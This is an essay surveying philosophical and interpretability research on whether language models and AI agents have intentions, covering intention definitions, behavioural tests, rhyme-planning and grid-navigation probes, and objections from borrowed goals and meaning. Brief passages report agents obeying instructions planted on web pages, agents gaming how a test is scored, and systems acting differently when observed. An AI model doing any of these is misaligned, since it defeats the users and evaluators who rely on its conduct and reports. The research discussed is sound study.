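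Suppose that the shopping agent can order beer or do nothing. It assigns a value of 10 to having beer in the fridge this evening. If it orders, it subtracts 3 for delivery and another 2 because the courier's ring will wake the baby next door. It assigns a probability of 0.2 to Ruth's flatmate remembering to bring beer home himself, and it can't find out whether he will.

Ordering guarantees beer, so its expected utility is 10 − 3 − 2 = 5. Doing nothing gives 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the agent orders. To see what the agent intended, we calculate what the expected utility of doing nothing would have been if various effects of the order had been guaranteed.

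| Guaranteed although the agent does nothing | Expected utility of doing nothing | At least 5? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | no |
| The baby wakes | 2 − 2 = 0 | no |
| Beer, if the flatmate remembers | 2 | no |
| Beer, if the flatmate forgets | (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 10) = 10 | yes |
| Beer, if the flatmate forgets, and the baby wakes | 10 − 2 = 8 | yes |

If beer were guaranteed on the evenings when the flatmate forgets, the order would be pointless, so the agent intentionally causes there to be beer on those evenings. It doesn't intentionally cause this when he remembers, because the beer would have been there anyway. Guaranteeing both the beer and the baby's waking also gives a figure above 5, but guaranteeing the beer alone was enough, so condition 3 excludes the waking. The agent foresaw that the baby would wake but did not intend it.

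The result doesn't depend on the agent disliking the side effect. If the ring instead pleased a lonely neighbour, and the agent valued her pleasure at 2, ordering would be worth 9. Doing nothing would be worth 10 if the beer were guaranteed anyway, so her pleasure would be a welcome side effect. If the agent valued her pleasure at 4, ordering would be worth 11. The agent would then do better to order even if the beer were guaranteed, so her pleasure would be part of its reason for ordering.

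### What the definition leaves out

Lawyers distinguish direct intent, which covers what someone wants to achieve, from indirect intent, which also covers side effects that are almost certain. Someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it may not want to kill the passengers, but the law can still treat the killing as intended. Ward and colleagues chose to capture only direct intent.

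Their definition also depends on which variables the modeller chooses. It separates the baby from the beer only because they are different variables. If a single variable stood for "the courier comes, rings and delivers", the agent would count as intending all of it.

Condition 3 can also exclude too much. Suppose the flatmate never buys beer, and nine orders in ten go to one shop and the rest to another, with the same costs as before. Ordering is worth 5 and doing nothing is worth 0. Doing nothing would be worth 9 if beer were guaranteed only when the first shop would have supplied it, but 1 if it were guaranteed only when the second would have. Only the first guarantee makes doing nothing at least as good as ordering. So if doing nothing is the only alternative, the agent counts as intentionally causing there to be beer when the first shop delivers but not when the second does. That can't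 be right, since it ordered for the same reason both times.

Ward and colleagues' account does not cover Ruth's intention at noon. They set aside intentions for the future and intentional action as separate notions, and their model contains only one decision. They suggest that choosing a policy captures commitment, because a policy fixes what the agent will do later. But a policy can include changing course whenever something slightly better turns up, which a commitment is supposed to prevent.

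### Testing from the outside

Applying the definition requires knowing what the agent believes and values, which is hard to find out for a trained network. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second version that uses only behaviour. Under this version, an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when the outcome is guaranteed. As in the first version, nothing superfluous may be included. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always adapts optimally to changes in its environment and departs from an alternative policy only to gain utility.

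One example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs towards a coin. Researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end, so getting the coin had not been its reason for running there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it, so by the behavioural test it had intended to get the coin.

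Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, it said to call the emergency services and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, they gave it the goal of making a user say "banana", and it started hinting about yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana but continued when the user mentioned an apple.

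A third test went wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, or that the name may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. The added sentence was meant only to guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4, but it also gave the model new information. The aspirin test has the same weakness, since a user with an ambulance coming is in a different medical situation. An agent with a fridge sensor would allow a cleaner test, because someone could put beer in the fridge.

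The behavioural test also attributes intentions to too many systems. A thermostat stops heating if the room is guaranteed to be warm, so by this test it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the test covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent. Philosophers usually recognise an intermediate category of behaviour that is purposeful but not intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Harry Frankfurt's example of a spider's movements. The behavioural test detects this kind of purpose, but it is not enough to show the commitments that Bratman describes.

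*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes a score instead of a verdict, an "intention quotient" for investigating harm done by autonomous systems. It measures how close an agent came to making an outcome as likely as it could. A car that did almost everything possible to hit a pedestrian would score near 1. The score is useful evidence, but Strategic Bomber would also score highly on killing the children, because the best way to destroy the factory also kills them. Something like the guarantee test is still needed to distinguish intended outcomes from side effects.

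### Five properties to look for inside a model

Iwan Williams looks for intentions inside the network. In *Intention-like representations in language models?* he takes five properties from the philosophical literature and compares a model's internal states with them. As he explains on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, human intentions typically have all five:

- Directive function: like Ruth's shopping list, an intention has the job of changing the world to fit it.
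- Distality: an intention can be close to the act or far from it. People intend to click their fingers now and to retire in their sixties.
- Abstraction: an intention can be detailed or vague. A dancer may intend an exact sequence of movements, while someone who intends to find a well-paid job has left nearly everything open.
- Commitment: an intention settles what to do when desires conflict, fits with the person's other intentions, and stays in place unless there is good reason to reconsider it.
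- Planning: an intention feeds into further reasoning by calling for means and by filtering out incompatible plans.

The properties depend on one another. An abstract intention needs planning to fill in its details, and planning achieves little unless the planner has committed to something. Commitment and planning make little sense for a state that only describes the world.

Williams doesn't offer the list as an agreed definition. He thinks that "Do language models have intentions?" may have no clear yes or no answer, because a state can have some of these properties without the others, and can have several of them to varying degrees. An animal might have intentions about the next five minutes but none about next year. Describing how a state resembles an intention would then tell us more than classifying it as one or not. He reaches a mixed verdict on the models he examined.

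*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a stricter procedure in order to criticise it. Researchers would list the standard features of belief, desire and intention, and call an internal state an intention if it matched only the list for intention. This would give a clear answer, but the answer would depend on how many features they listed.

Williams's approach avoids that problem, but simply counting a state's properties would be a mistake, because directive function and commitment matter more than distality and abstraction. Someone who could never think beyond the next minute could still intend to click their fingers, so an intention doesn't have to be distant. But if this person's decisions never settled what they did, and every passing desire reopened the matter, we would say they had desires but no intentions. A state with every property except commitment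 would be closer to a detailed wish than to an intention.

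## Do current systems have states that work like intentions?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it seems to choose the last word of a line before it writes the first. In Anthropic's example, the first line is about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line has to rhyme with the first and make sense after it. Anthropic's researchers had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

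Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and found something different.

1. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active.
2. The "rabbit" features activated other features to do with comparisons, which helped to produce the words "like a".
3. At the end of the line, the "rabbit" features promoted the word itself.

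When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote words that led up to "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended its line with that word 70% of the time, and changed the rest of the line to lead up to it. In a poem about moonlight, for example, a line that had ended in "the peaceful night" became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Activating the features at other points in the text had no effect.

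This is good evidence of two things that intentions do. The "rabbit" features represent a word the model has not yet written, and they help bring it about. They also guide the choice of means, because the words in between change to suit the ending. But the plan covers only one line of verse, so the experiment can't show a commitment that survives delays and distractions. It also didn't reveal a step at which the network weighed "rabbit" against "habit" and chose one for a reason. Texts about carrots often mention rabbits, so association alone may have put "rabbit" ahead.

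### How far ahead other models plan

Other researchers have looked for the same ability in models whose weights anyone can download. *What's the Plan?* reports that changing the activations of many such models can change which rhyme they produce. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of models at more than ten sizes. Their probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and did so better in larger models. But when they altered those activations, they found that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, used the information there to produce its rhyme.

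*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a strict definition of planning, in which one internal state must help cause both a later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. When a model is about to name someone's job, a feature for "accountant" can make it write "an" rather than "a", and removing the feature changes the output. When writing couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

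In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) found even less planning in two small models. One test used a poem that stopped just before the end of its last line, "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for words that rhyme with "about" and activated the feature for "around". The probability of "around" rose from about 5 in 100 million to 46%, but only when he made the change at the last token before the answer. Making it at the line break did nothing, so the behavior was closer to choosing the next word than to planning a line.

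Jacopin calls the models' choices irrevocable commitments because no later layer corrects them, even when they are wrong. These choices stay fixed whether or not there is a good reason to change them, whereas a commitment in Bratman's sense gives way when there is a good reason to reconsider.

### Williams's two candidates

Williams uses the "rabbit" features as one of two case studies to compare models' internal states with human intentions. The other comes from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2024). If a prompt reads "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model will usually continue with "down", so it must have picked up from the examples that the task is to give opposites. Todd and colleagues found that a small number of attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, carry a compact representation of the task,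 which they called a function vector. As Williams explains on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, adding the vector for opposites while a model processes the single word "common" makes it answer "rare", although the prompt contains no examples or instructions.

A function vector resembles an intention because it represents a task and causes the model to do it. Williams checked both candidates against his five properties.

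| Property | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | Activating the state makes the model produce the matching output | While the model is still reading a prompt, the same state produces no output |
| Distality | Some states concern words at least ten tokens ahead | People can intend things decades ahead |
| Abstraction | One vector covers the opposites of many different words | It is unclear how abstract these states can become |
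| Planning | "Rabbit" shapes the words that lead up to it | The evidence comes only from the rhyme experiment |
| Commitment | Little so far | Rival words go on influencing the line |

Whether a state has a directive function also depends on how it came about. In pretraining, a model doesn't produce any text of its own. If a state's function is whatever training selected it for, a function vector's function in a purely pretrained model may be to predict text, and its ability to produce text may be a side effect. Posttraining often rewards models for text they have produced, so the same kind of state could have a directive function in a chatbot but not in the base model.

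The evidence for abstraction is weaker than it first appears. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, compared function vectors for the same concept taken from open-ended and multiple-choice questions and found that they had almost nothing in common. A vector that makes a model give opposites may therefore represent something like "give the opposite in this format". The researchers also found other vectors that represent a concept more consistently across formats, so models may also have the more abstract state.

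Williams thinks the candidate states differ from human intentions most in commitment. Once Ruth intends to go to the shop, her desire to see a film no longer pulls her towards the cinema. In the rhyme experiment, however, "rabbit" and "habit" were active together and both influenced the line. Because outputs are sampled, a model that usually ends the line with "rabbit" may sometimes end it with "habit" when run again on the same prompt. Williams suspects this lack of commitment is fundamental, since these networks always have many features active at once, which may only ever bias the output. But he allows that researchers may yet find a state that does settle what the model will do.

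Friedman and Duede, in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, object that people also keep alternatives in mind. Someone who intends to take the train may choose a hotel near the bus station in case of a strike. The alternative affects how they plan the trip, but they are still committed to the train. The rhyme experiment partly supports this comparison, because the model produced "habit" when the researchers blocked "rabbit". But the traveller takes the bus only if something goes wrong with the train, whereas a model can produce "habit" through sampling even when nothing has interfered with "rabbit". To show that "habit" was a fallback, researchers would have to find that it normally has an effect only when "rabbit" is unavailable.

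The commitment may also lie in the growing text rather than inside the network. A separate program picks each token, and the model then has to continue from it, so the text can settle a choice that the activations had left open. For example, once the line reads "His hunger was like a starving", "rabbit" fits much better than "habit".

Williams concludes that models have states that resemble intentions in several respects and differ from them in others, and that they may simply be borderline cases. In *Artificial Artists and their Intentions*, he and five colleagues go somewhat further. They distinguish three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for creating a work of art, and argue that all three may arise in at least some generative models.

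### An agent that crosses a grid

Writing a couplet involves very little action. Arghal and colleagues studied an agent that had to move through a grid to a target square, so they could compare its internal states with a series of choices. The agent ran on GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available reasoning model from OpenAI. It received each grid as text, with one token per square, which showed the walls, the target and the agent's position. It chose one move at a time. The researchers ran the agent ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

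The agent made more mistakes on larger and more cluttered grids. But rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the target made no significant difference, which suggests that the agent wasn't relying on accidental features of the layout. It could also handle an intermediate step. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the target in every run.

The researchers then removed the door and left the key. If the agent had been fetching the key only to open the door, it should now have ignored the key. It mostly did, but it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. So the agent's behaviour mostly followed its goal, but an association could still lead it to make moves that didn't serve that goal.

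To find out what the agent represented, the researchers trained probes on the model's activations from before it wrote out its reasoning. The probes classified each square as containing the agent, the target, a wall or nothing. Nonlinear probes got about 70% of squares right. Their accuracy was highest on 11 × 11 grids, at 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for linear probes. The resulting map placed the agent and the target, on average, less than two squares from their true positions, but it showed the walls poorly.

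The researchers then checked the agent's moves against this map, counting a move as correct if it lay on a shortest route to the target.

| Grid | Moves correct on the real grid | Moves correct on the decoded map | Mistakes on the real grid that were correct on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
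| Mazes of all sizes | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Across all conditions, 57.9% of the agent's mistakes were correct moves on the decoded map. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from a poor grasp of where things were, and that the agent was still trying to reach the target. Similarly, if Ruth gets on a bus that doesn't go to the shop, she may still intend to go there and be wrong about the bus, but someone who only watched her might conclude that she had changed her mind.

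The explanation isn't fully convincing, because the decoded map predicted the agent's moves less well than the real grid did (82.5% against about 87%, averaged over grid sizes). If the agent was acting on the decoded map, we would expect that map to predict its moves better. The researchers attribute the difference to forcing a blurred position into a single square. When they allowed several possible positions, the map accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But allowing more positions also makes any given move more likely to count as correct.

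A second kind of probe tested for a plan. It had to predict the agent's next ten moves at once, so it couldn't use earlier moves to guess later ones. The best probe predicted the first move 41.5% of the time from activations before the written reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations after it, compared with 25% for a random guess. For longer sequences, the earlier activations contained more information. The probe predicted all of the first five moves in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The map also became harder to read after the reasoning, with its accuracy falling from 75% to 60%. The model seems to represent the grid and the route roughly before it reasons, and to represent its next move more clearly afterwards.

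The comparison with random guessing makes the plan look more impressive than it is, because a route often continues in the same direction for several squares. A probe might also compute a likely route from the positions of the agent and the target, even if the model had never represented that route. Larger probes didn't consistently do better than smaller ones, which is evidence against this possibility but doesn't rule it out.

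Changing the activations is a better test than reading them, but so far it has given little evidence that the agent uses a plan. Altering a single layer at the points the researchers had been reading didn't change the agent's moves. The moves changed only when they altered every layer at once, either at the tokens that described the grid or at the token just before the move. For the grid tokens, that is almost the same as showing the model a different grid. The rhyme experiment therefore gives better evidence that a plan causes behaviour, although that plan is only a few words long. The grid experiment looked for a longer plan but hasn't shown that the agent uses it.

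### Plans that coding agents write

Coding agents work on tasks that can take hundreds of steps, and they commonly write down their plans. Suppose someone asks an agent to show a shop's closing times on its website. The agent may write a list: find the page, store the times in the database, display them, run the tests. It works through the list and marks off each item. If the database rejects the times because they are in the wrong format, the agent adds a step to convert them and returns to the original list.

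This looks a lot like Bratman's description of intention. The goal stays fixed while the agent works out the means, the plan rules out steps that would conflict with it, and the agent repairs the part that failed without reconsidering whether to do the task. The plan also lasts much longer than the plan for a line of verse, although the most obvious thing that lasts is a piece of text.

If Ruth left her shopping list at home, she would still have the intention it records. An agent depends on its list much more, because it carries only the text so far and the activations computed from that text from one step to the next. If someone deleted the list and everything that referred to it, the agent could make a new plan from the original request, but the new plan might well be different.

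In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man called Otto, who has a poor memory and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. They argued that a museum's address in the notebook can be one of Otto's beliefs, because he uses the notebook as other people use their memories. A functionalist could similarly say that the agent's intention consists of the written plan together with a network that reliably reads it and acts on it. The text alone would not be enough, because it doesn't affect what the agent does unless the network reads it.

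Researchers can test whether a given plan has this role. They could change one item in the list halfway through, for example from "show closing times" to "show opening times", and remove other clues about which was wanted. If the agent shows opening times, the text was guiding it. If it still shows closing times, the list was at most a record of something stored elsewhere, perhaps in activations from earlier text. When researchers cut short or altered a chain of thought, the results varied between tasks, so the answer may also vary between plans.

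An agent's plan is easier to check than its explanation of what it did, because anyone can compare the plan with what the agent does next. When Claude 3.5 Haiku described how it had added two numbers, researchers could show that the description was false only by looking inside the network. Even when an agent follows its plan, that isn't enough to show that the plan works like an intention. A model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to follow "step 2" with something that looks like step 2, so the plan might only be a self-fulfilling prediction.

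Repairs are better evidence, because the agent can't fix the failed database step properly without keeping track of what the step was for. Otherwise it couldn't tell which replacements would work. A sceptic can reply that the training data contains countless examples of programmers fixing failed steps. That may explain how the model acquired the ability, but it doesn't show that the agent lacks it, just as learning to plan from her parents doesn't show that Ruth can't plan.

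Agents are less reliable when it comes to commitment. A long task can produce more text than the model can process, and if the program then shortens the text, part of the plan may be lost. An agent may also follow an unrelated instruction it finds on a web page, whereas a person wouldn't usually abandon an intention because a poster told them to do something else. How well an agent resists such distractions depends on its training and on the software around the model, so two agents that use the same model can differ in commitment.

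People who investigate misbehaving agents already explain the misbehavior by the agents' aims. In August 2026, METR judged that a group of OpenAI's agents that misbehaved in a test seemed mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. Others can check this explanation, because it implies that agents that already knew how the scoring worked would have had much less reason to misbehave.

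### Representing someone else's intention

Finding a representation of an intention inside a model doesn't show that the model has that intention. Someone reading a crime novel can work out that the butler intends to poison the duke without sharing that intention. Representing people's intentions can help language models predict text. If a text begins "Ruth checked the fridge, picked up her bag and looked at the bus timetable. She was going to", a model that represents Ruth as intending to buy something will predict the next words better than one that doesn't.

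The computer scientist Jacob Andreas argued in 2022 that a model that predicts text may sometimes infer rough and incomplete representations of what the writer, or a person in the text, believes, wants and intends. He claimed that these representations affect the model's output in the same way that a speaker's intentions affect what the speaker says.

A study from July 2026 found that some models represented what a person wanted from a message, but that this represented intention didn't guide their behaviour. In the same way, someone may realise that a guest wants to leave but keep talking. When the researchers strengthened activations closely tied to the representation, the models did what the person wanted about as reliably as if someone had told them to. At that strength, the change could even make a model go against an explicit request.

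If a probe detects "intends to deceive" while a model writes dialogue for a con artist, it may therefore have found only the con artist's intention. One way to check is to see what else the state affects. If the model also has access to the user's files, its own intention to deceive the user could affect what it does with them, whereas a representation of the con artist's intention should affect only the con artist's lines.

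The distinction between having an intention and representing a character's intention is harder to draw for the helpful assistant. When a chatbot answers a question, the model produces the words of a character whose actions are also the system's actions. If the model represents the assistant as intending to book a train, and this representation leads it to compare fares and pay for a ticket, a functionalist has little reason to say that the intention is only represented. Someone who denies that the assistant has any mental states will say that the intention is still a character's, even though the character can use a booking system.

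### Keeping a log of a model's thoughts

Most methods researchers use to look inside networks find concepts, such as "rabbit" or "Texas". In a 2025 paper, Chalmers argued that researchers should also try to find propositional attitudes, and called this project "propositional interpretability". To explain what the shopping agent is doing, we need to know whether it believes that there is beer in the fridge, wants there to be some or intends to put some there. We can't learn that just from seeing that "beer" and "fridge" are active.

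Chalmers set researchers the goal of what he calls thought logging, which means building a system that records an AI's relevant attitudes as they change. At one point, the log for the shopping agent might read:

- Believes: there is no beer in the fridge.
- Wants: there to be beer in the fridge this evening.
- Believes: the first shop has sold out.
- Intends: to order from the second shop.

Nobody can yet produce such a log for a working agent. The grid experiment comes closest among the studies described here, because its probes detect something like beliefs about where things are and something like a plan for the next few moves. But the researchers chose in advance what the probes would look for, and a full log would also have to detect attitudes that nobody had thought to look for.

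Friedman and Duede think that looking inside a model is the wrong way to start, because the same internal evidence often fits several mental states. One of their examples is acceptance, which Bratman distinguished from belief. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of the trial without believing it. Both states can guide what she says in court, but we could tell them apart by what she does elsewhere, such as whether she would leave the client alone with her handbag. A probe that finds a state marking a claim as true doesn't show whether the model believes the claim or accepts it for the task at hand.

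Friedman and Duede compare this with research on the brain. Some fish find their prey by sensing disturbances in a weak electric field. Scientists had studied the fish's nervous system using signals that covered the whole body, but after watching the fish hunt, they realised that prey produce much more local signals. Using local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should first study what models do in many situations, by varying the prompt, the tools, the earlier conversation and the training. They recommend severe tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability in question.

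Their argument is persuasive about intention in particular, because commitment depends partly on what a system would do if circumstances changed. A snapshot of the network can't show whether an agent would stick to its plan if a slightly better offer came along. But behaviour, like internal evidence, can fit several explanations. The grid agent's wrong turns looked like a failure to pursue the target until the probes suggested that it had the target's location wrong. Friedman and Duede also acknowledge that some systems may behave differently when they detect that they are being observed, in which case testing them in more situations may only produce more of the behaviour they show under observation.

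A line in a thought log would therefore have to pass both kinds of test. If the log read "intends to order from the second shop", changing the state behind that line should change what the agent orders. The agent should also keep to the second shop when a third advertises a small discount, and drop the plan when someone puts beer in the fridge. The rhyme experiment was a test of the first kind, and the key without a door was a simple version of the second. Researchers have not yet run both tests on the same plan in an agent that works for hours.

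## Are there reasons why current systems could not have intentions at all?

Some philosophers would say that an agent intended nothing even if it passed both tests, in which researchers change the state behind its plan and change its circumstances. They argue that its goals belong to other people, that nothing matters to it, or that it can't have the intentions a speaker needs to mean anything.

### Goals that come from other people

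The argument from borrowed goals runs as follows.

1. A system intends something only if it is pursuing a goal of its own.
2. A goal that someone else gave it is not its own.
3. People gave current AI systems all their goals, through training or through requests, and any further goals the systems set themselves are only means to those.
4. Therefore current AI systems intend nothing.

An alarm clock fits this description. It rings at seven because Ruth wants to get up, and the only intention involved is hers. On this view, the shopping agent is like the alarm clock, but much more complex. Its search for a second shop would be pointless if Ruth didn't want beer, so we should say that Ruth bought beer with the help of a machine.

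The point about means would also rule out most of what people intend in a day, since most of it is only a means to something else. Ruth has no reason to catch the bus apart from the beer, but she still intends to catch it.

The claim that a borrowed goal can't be one's own faces a similar problem. People got their hunger from evolution and many of their ambitions from their upbringing. Someone might object that evolution is not a person and had no purposes for us. But breeders selected border collies for herding because farmers wanted their sheep moved, and shepherds whistle to tell the dogs which way to drive them. A collie that runs round the flock to head off a stray still seems to intend to turn it back.

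Employees are a closer comparison. Suppose a manager tells Ruth's colleague Tom to order beer for the office party. Tom doesn't drink and isn't going, but he still intends to order the beer, and will try another supplier if the usual one has run out. A defender of the argument can reply that Tom has his own reason, to keep his job. If we keep asking why he is ordering the beer, we eventually reach something Tom wants, whereas with the agent we reach something Ruth wants. This is the best version of the argument, but Tom wants to keep his job so that he can eat and pay his rent, and he never chose to want those things. If a goal has to originate with the person who pursues it, Tom has no goals of his own either.

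*Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) makes the same point about free will, which many people would expect to require more than intention does. List proposes that a free agent is one that acts on beliefs and desires, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through its mental states. Such an agent need not have controlled everything that made it what it is. A judge who asks whether someone broke a contract freely doesn't ask whether they chose their own character, because nobody could meet that standard.

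Under List's test, a mental state controls an action if the person would not have acted without it and would still have acted with it in similar circumstances. The state's origin doesn't matter, so Tom's intention passes even though it began with an email from his manager. A goal that began with Ruth's request could pass in the same way, though List doesn't claim that any current AI system has free will.

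A related objection is that AI systems take no initiative and act only when someone prompts them. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, which is an agent for only part of the year. He also discusses the idea that corporations are puppets of outside forces, which the philosopher Kendy Hess rejects because corporations respond to reasons in their own way. The puppet comparison helps show when a borrowed goal would rule out intention. A puppeteer supplies every movement as well as the purpose, so the puppet will walk into a chair on the stage unless the puppeteer reacts. Ruth supplies only the purpose, and she may be in a meeting, unaware that the first shop has sold out.

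Perhaps an agent's goal is its own if the agent can assess and reject it. Tom could refuse to order the beer if he thought the party was a bad idea. Models refuse some requests too, but Millière (2025) argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that current training methods reinforce shallow behavioral dispositions without giving models a real capacity to deliberate about norms. If he is right, we should doubt that models are autonomous or responsible for what they do. But this would be a poor reason to deny that they have intentions, since a collie or a one-year-old reaching for a cup has intentions without being able to deliberate about norms.

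The origin of a goal does matter for deciding who is to blame when something goes wrong. If the shopping agent spends Ruth's rent on beer, we will want to know whether she, the developers or the shop gave it the goal that led to this. But we can answer that question without settling whether the agent had an intention.

### Having nothing to lose

A different argument starts from what the agent lacks as a kind of thing.

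1. A system can intend an outcome only if the outcome matters to it.
2. Outcomes matter only to a system with needs, which has to keep acting in order to go on existing.
3. Current AI systems have no such needs.
4. Therefore they intend nothing.

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued along these lines in the mid-twentieth century. A torpedo can steer towards a ship, but it continues to exist when it is switched off, whereas an organism ceases to exist if it stops exchanging matter with its surroundings for long enough. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and others later developed this idea into enactivism, the view that minds grow out of the activity by which living things maintain themselves. One of their examples is a bacterium that swims towards sugar, which is food only because the bacterium needs it to keep itself going. List cites a related argument by Farnsworth from 2017 that present-day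 robots lack free will because they are not "Kantian wholes", meaning things whose parts exist by means of one another and for the sake of the whole, as an animal's organs do.

If the shopping agent fails to get any beer, its network's weights do not change. Frankish likewise argued against attributing most desires to chatbots, on the grounds that they lack needs.

This argument is more attractive than the argument from borrowed goals because it doesn't exclude infants, animals or employees, all of whom are alive and can come to harm. Its weakness is that "matter" has two senses. An outcome can matter to a system in the sense that the system adjusts what it does to bring the outcome about, or in the sense that the outcome is good or bad for the system. Intention clearly requires something like the first sense, but needs are relevant to the second. The argument works only if a system can't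 pursue an outcome without standing to gain or lose by it, which functionalists deny.

List defines beliefs and desires by what they represent, without mentioning life. He adds that the same system can have several correct descriptions. We can describe a person as a collection of neurons or as someone who votes, and a machine as a series of binary operations or as something with goals. On his view, we have good evidence that a system is an agent if we can't adequately explain what it does without treating it as one. He gives companies and other organised groups as examples of agents that are not organisms.

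An enactivist can answer that companies are made up of people, who do have needs, and that a company can go bankrupt. A better example for the functionalist is an intention that serves no need of the person who has it. A dying woman may change her will so that her neighbour gets the piano. She will not be there to enjoy the result, and changing the will does nothing to keep her alive, but she certainly intends her neighbour to have it. The enactivist can say that only a creature with a long history of needs could come to care about neighbours and pianos. That may well be true, but then needs explain how human beings came to have intentions, and the claim that nothing could acquire them in another way requires a separate argument.

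Suppose we also give the shopping agent a need: it has to earn commission to pay for the computers it runs on, and its owner will delete it if the money runs out. An enactivist would probably say that this is only another rule imposed from outside, because the agent still doesn't produce and repair its own parts as a bacterium does. That reply excludes the machine, but it makes the argument harder to accept. If two agents plan in the same way, keep to their plans equally well and respond to the same changes, it is hard to see why only the one that makes its own parts should have intentions. The enactivist has a more plausible case about welfare, because without needs it is hard to say what would be good or bad for a machine.

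### What a speaker has to intend

Ruth wants her flatmate to know that there is no beer. She could leave the empty carton on the kitchen table and hope that he draws the right conclusion, or she could tell him. The British philosopher Paul Grice used contrasts of this kind in 1957 to explain what it is for a person to mean something. When Ruth tells her flatmate that there is no beer, she intends:

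1. that he should come to believe that there is no beer;
2. that he should recognise that she intends this; and
3. that he should believe it partly because he recognises it.

If Ruth leaves the carton, she intends only that he come to believe it. He would reach the same conclusion if he thought she had forgotten to throw the carton away. Grice's condition is demanding because it requires Ruth to intend something about what someone else believes and what he recognises in her.

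Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, build an argument on a view of this kind:

1. What someone produces has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if they have suitable intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models can't have the attitudes required.
3. Therefore what they produce has no meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." Sita says it because she believes she has seen the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false. If so, the word "bat" referred to the animal because that is what she had in mind. They extend this to all language, since sounds and marks could mean anything, and a speaker has to be following one set of conventions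 rather than another. For example, "There is something in the boot" might be about a car in London and footwear in Toronto.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye require speakers to have an implicit intention, which means that a thought explains what the speaker says. If Sita's concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", she means the animal. They don't expect speakers to go through Grice's steps consciously, because a child can use words competently without having the concept of a convention. Children who have begun to talk can therefore meet the requirement, as can employees who pass on a manager's message.

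Some argue that current systems could not have intentions at all. One reason they give is that models break text into tokens that often don't correspond to units of meaning. For example, the letters "bat" have the same numerical code whether the text is about the animal or the sports equipment. Another is that networks of the same type can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing indicates to the network that its data is language. A third is that training rewards a model for predicting tokens, so the most it could intend is to predict the next one.

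The point about "bat" applies only to the network's input, because attention then updates the word's representation using the surrounding words. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) describes how training leads the network to represent "racket" differently when it occurs near "tennis" and "serve" than when it occurs near "din" and "banging".

This creates a difficulty for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because by their own account an implicit intention is a connection between an internal representation and an output. Researchers found such a connection when they replaced a model's internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" and its answer changed. One could still argue that neither pattern is about an animal, which returns us to the dispute about grounding. But if the argument depends on what a model's internal states represent, findings about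 those states might be able to answer it.

### Words that nobody means

The conclusion that chatbots produce meaningless text is hard to accept. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot replies that a bat can, Hattiangadi and Schoubye say there is no fact about whether "bat" in the reply means the animal or the piece of sports equipment. The reader in effect pretends that a competent English speaker wrote the reply and chooses the most useful interpretation, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz meaning". We would do the same if an ant crawling over sand happened to leave a trail that looked like a sentence. A photocopy of a book differs from a chatbot's reply because it preserves what the author wrote, whereas a model composes new text.

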